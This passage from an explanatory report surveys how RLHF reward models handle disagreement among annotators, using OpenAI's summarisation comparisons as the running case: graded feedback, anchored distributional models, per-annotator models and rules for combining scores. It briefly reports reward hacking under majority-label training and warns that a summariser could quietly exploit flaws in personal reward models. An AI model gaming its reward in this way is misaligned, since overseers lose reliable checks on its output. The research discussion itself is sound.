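### Getting a graded answer from one annotator

A single annotator can supply something like a soft label by saying how strong their preference is. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2025) turns such answers into percentages, for example treating "slightly better" as a 60% preference. If 60% of people would choose A, one person's forced choice gives 1 or 0, which is right on average but far off each time, while "slightly better" gives 0.6 directly. In the paper's experiments, graded answers produced better reward models than forced choices on both familiar and new kinds of data, and adding a certain share of ties also helped.

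The method depends on what the paper calls marginal unbiasedness, which means that the graded answers must average out to the share of people who prefer each option. This is plausible when annotators are unsure which summary is better, because the same features that make one person hesitate tend to divide a group. It is less plausible when tastes differ. An annotator who strongly dislikes long summaries may mark the shorter one as "definitely better", even though half of all readers would choose the longer one.

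OpenAI could have used this approach without collecting new data, since its annotators had already marked their confidence on every comparison. It could also have used the pairs in the shared pool to check the percentages. If about 60% of their colleagues agreed with annotators who marked "possibly better", 60% would be the right label.

Graded answers give annotators more room to exaggerate. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe a case where annotators state their support for each option as a percentage. The aggregation rule takes the lowest support anyone gives each option, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose one annotator supports the first answer at 60% and everyone else supports it at 20%. If they all report honestly, it gets 33%. If the first annotator claims 87% instead, it gets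 the 60% they wanted. A forced choice would have limited this annotator to one vote. Park and colleagues show that charging annotators for the harm their reports do to others removes the incentive to exaggerate, but acknowledge that developers rarely impose such charges.

### Giving each summary a range of scores

A single score cannot distinguish a summary that everybody finds acceptable from one that half of readers love and half dislike. Distributional reward models try to do so by predicting a range. In the Gaussian version, each summary has an average score $r$ and a spread $s$, and the chance of preferring A is

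$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution's S-shaped curve, which turns a gap into a probability much as $\sigma$ does. A large spread can mean that readers differ or that the model is unsure.

Comparisons alone cannot determine both a summary's score and its spread. A 60% preference implies a score gap of 0.36 if every summary has a spread of 1, but a gap of 1.07 if every summary has a spread of 3. Multiplying all scores and spreads by the same factor does not change any prediction, so collecting more votes cannot establish which scale is correct. Fang and colleagues suggest that this is why Gaussian models have done little better than ordinary ones.

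They propose also asking whether each answer, judged on its own, passes a low standard and whether it passes a high one. Suppose the two standards lie at 0 and 2 on the score scale. If 84% of readers find a summary acceptable and 16% find it excellent, its average score must be 1 and its spread 1. If the figures for another summary are 69% and 31%, its average is also 1 but its spread is 2, which means readers disagree more about it. The researchers proved that two such standards, which they call anchors, are enough to determine both the average and the spread.

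The experiments used a DeepSeek language model's judgements of the answers as anchors. Accuracy on RewardBench rose to 80.4% with the MultiPref data and 83.8% with HelpSteer3. On PPE-P the figures were 58.2% and 61.4%, about the same as without anchors. Some of the improvement probably comes from the DeepSeek judgements, which the ordinary reward models did not have, rather than from the better treatment of disagreement.

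A developer who knows the spread can choose cautiously among several answers by ranking them by the average minus the spread. The agreed summary above then scores 0 and the divisive one −1. Fang and colleagues found that more cautious rankings picked better answers, as judged by a separate reward model. Reinforcement learning with anchors also remained stable, whereas training with majority labels soon led to reward hacking. Both results concern chatbots and rely on an automatic judge.

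OpenAI had suitable anchors because its annotators had rated some summaries from 1 to 7. However, a rule that marks down divisive summaries favours inoffensive ones even more than the Borda count does, because it penalises a summary for dividing readers even when its average is higher than theirs.

### Separate reward models for separate annotators

If people's tastes differ, a developer can keep their judgements separate instead of combining them. OpenAI's release makes this possible because it records who made each comparison. The public files contain more comparisons than OpenAI reported training on. The training part alone has about 92,900, made by 53 people.

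Park and colleagues chose the five busiest annotators and took 5,373 training comparisons from each. Together these make up 29% of the training data, so these five people had far more influence on the pooled data than the average annotator. The researchers fitted one reward model to all five, a separate final layer for each annotator, and a separate final layer for each of two groups that the method formed automatically. All versions started from a summariser trained by imitation. The researchers then measured how often each model scored the chosen summary higher on 6,190 other comparisons by the same people.

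With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, both the personal and the grouped versions beat the pooled one by a statistically significant margin, but only when the upper layers of the network were also trained. Training only a final layer for each person on a fixed network worked less well, presumably because the fixed network did not represent the qualities on which these people differed.

This is the best direct evidence that OpenAI's annotators had stable differences that a model can learn. If their differences had been only random mistakes, fitting them separately would not have helped. But the test covered only five people, who had made unusually many comparisons, and each version ran only three times. The experiment also did not include summaries written for each person, so it is unclear whether the annotators would have noticed any improvement.

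Park and colleagues also proved error bounds that show a tradeoff in how finely people are divided. With more groups, the members of each group are more alike, so treating them alike introduces less bias. But each group also has fewer comparisons, which makes its scores noisier.

Training a separate model for each group leaves each model with fewer comparisons. OpenAI found that halving the number of comparisons lowered its reward models' accuracy by about 1.1 points, so separate models for two equal groups would each lose about that much. On pairs where the groups want opposite summaries, a pooled model can match only one group's preference and so averages 50%, while separate models might reach about 71%. By this rough estimate, separate models are more accurate overall if the groups want opposite summaries in more than about one pair in 20. Eighty fully separate models, with around 800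 comparisons each, would lose about 7 points. The true loss would probably be larger, since Gao and colleagues found that reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

### A result too close to chance

Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, applied the grouping idea to 21 of OpenAI's annotators. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model learned a profile of 16 numbers for each annotator, and they used these profiles to form two groups. A pooled reward model correctly predicted 52.1% of choices, while the models for the two groups correctly predicted 53.2% and 52.7%.

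These figures show very little, because guessing would give 50% accuracy. OpenAI's reward model of about the same size was far more accurate on the same kind of comparison, so the pooled model here had barely learned what makes a summary good. An increase of about one point could come from slightly better training, from chance, or from one group's test pairs being easier. The increase also doesn't show how much grouping would improve a reward model that works.

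The groups may be arbitrary. The highest similarity Shashidhar and colleagues point out between two annotators' 16-number profiles is 0.45, on a scale from −1 to 1. The 21 annotators form 210 pairs, and about seven of those would exceed 0.45 if the profiles were random numbers. The researchers describe their work as preliminary.

### Sharing most of the model

More recent methods try to learn a person's taste from few comparisons by sharing almost everything else. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, build each person's reward from a small set of scores that everyone has in common:

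$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{i,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Each $\phi_k$ is a shared score for summary $y$ of post $x$, learned from everyone's comparisons, and $w_{i,k}$ is the weight that person $i$ gives to it. The weights are never negative and add up to 1. For a new person, training keeps the shared scores fixed and fits only the weights.

Suppose one shared score measures accuracy and another measures coverage. The accurate wedding-dress summary gets 2 for accuracy and 0 for coverage, and the fuller one gets 0 and 2. Someone who puts 60% of the weight on coverage scores the fuller summary 1.2 and the accurate one 0.8, which gives them a 60% chance of choosing the fuller one, compared with 40% for someone with the opposite weights. A few dozen choices could be enough to estimate a person's weights, whereas training a whole reward model for that person would take thousands. In practice, nobody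 labels the shared scores, and they may not correspond to anything as clear as accuracy.

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same structure but trains it to adapt easily. During training, the method repeatedly takes a few of a person's comparisons, adjusts the weights, and checks the result on that person's other comparisons. It then changes the starting weights and the shared scores so that the next adjustment works better. It also puts extra emphasis on people whose choices it predicts badly, since ordinary training would accept worse predictions for them to improve the average. Both papers report better predictions than earlier methods for people outside the training data.

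Much of what a person wants can be predicted without personal data. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the better of two answers is the one that meets a particular user's stated needs. General reward models picked it 70–75% of the time without any information about the user, because most people want clear and useful answers. A judge that could see the user's needs was right about 98% of the time. For chatbots, shared standards therefore close about half the gap between guessing and near-perfect prediction. Personal preferences may matter less for summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, which leave less room for differences in style.

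### Combining the separate models again

A developer who needs one summary for everybody has to combine the personal scores at some point. Doing this last has the advantage that the rule is a deliberate choice. Park and colleagues use a family of rules with one adjustable number:

$$\text{combined score} = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\alpha r_i}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of people and $r_i$ is person $i$'s score for the summary. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, the rule takes the average. A large negative $\alpha$ gives almost all the influence to the least satisfied person, and a large positive $\alpha$ gives it to the most satisfied. In pooled training, nobody is asked to choose between these options, although the choice can change which summary is preferred. If two people score one summary 10 and 0 and another 4 and 4, the average favours the first, while giving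 priority to the less satisfied person favours the second.

The scores have to be comparable between people, though, and scores learned from choices are not, because they measure how consistently each person chooses rather than how much the outcome matters to them. Suppose one annotator picks the briefer summary 95% of the time, while two others pick the fuller one 70% of the time. The first annotator's scores differ by 2.94 in favour of brevity, and the others' by 0.85 each in favour of fullness. The average favours the briefer summary by 0.42, although two of the three annotators prefer the fuller one.

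### Should each reader have a personal standard?

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that training on pooled preferences serves an average user who may not exist. The problem grows with the number of preferences on which people differ. If 60% of readers prefer brevity, 60% a neutral tone and 60% plain words, and these preferences are independent, a standard that follows the majority on all three would fully suit only 22% of readers.

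Pooling preferences may do little harm. Hundreds of millions of people use models trained on pooled preferences and seem content. Gârbacea answers that these users have no personal version to compare, and that averages hide the people who are badly served. Both points are fair, but they do not show that the loss is large. A reader who would have liked a little more detail in a two-sentence summary of a Reddit post has lost little.

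A person's ratings can also be too unreliable to follow, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that some people rate inconsistently. A pooled model averages such ratings with everyone else's, while a personal model trained on a few of them could fit a passing mood instead of a lasting preference. Gârbacea proposes that systems treat stable preferences, such as a liking for technical detail, differently from those that change with the situation. That would require repeated judgements from each person, adding to the data that personal models already need.

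A shared reward model is easier to check than thousands of personal ones. OpenAI's researchers could look for flaws in a single model. With personal models, a weakness might appear only for some readers, and a summariser trained against them could exploit it without anyone noticing. A record of what each person likes to read can also reveal political views or health problems.

Gârbacea therefore proposes that style, length, format and technical level can vary by reader, but factual accuracy has to be the same for everyone. This would change the outcome for the wedding-dress summaries. Readers could choose how much of the bride's story to include, but neither a majority nor personal taste could justify attributing to her a doubt she never stated. A pooled reward model treats both coverage and accuracy as preferences and lets one compensate for the other.

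The boundary between style and content is harder to draw for news. A reader might always prefer summaries that leave out facts unfavourable to one party, and a system that learned this preference would personalise more than style. Gârbacea recognises this danger and suggests requiring a variety of viewpoints, which again means someone must set a standard for all readers.

Some disagreement disappears when people know what a summary is for, as it did when Kryściński and colleagues gave their workers questions to answer. OpenAI's annotators had to imagine a general reader. Telling them who would read the summary, and why, might have settled many of their disagreements without any new method. The trained model could then take the same information from its user, who would get a suitable summary without first supplying hundreds of comparisons.
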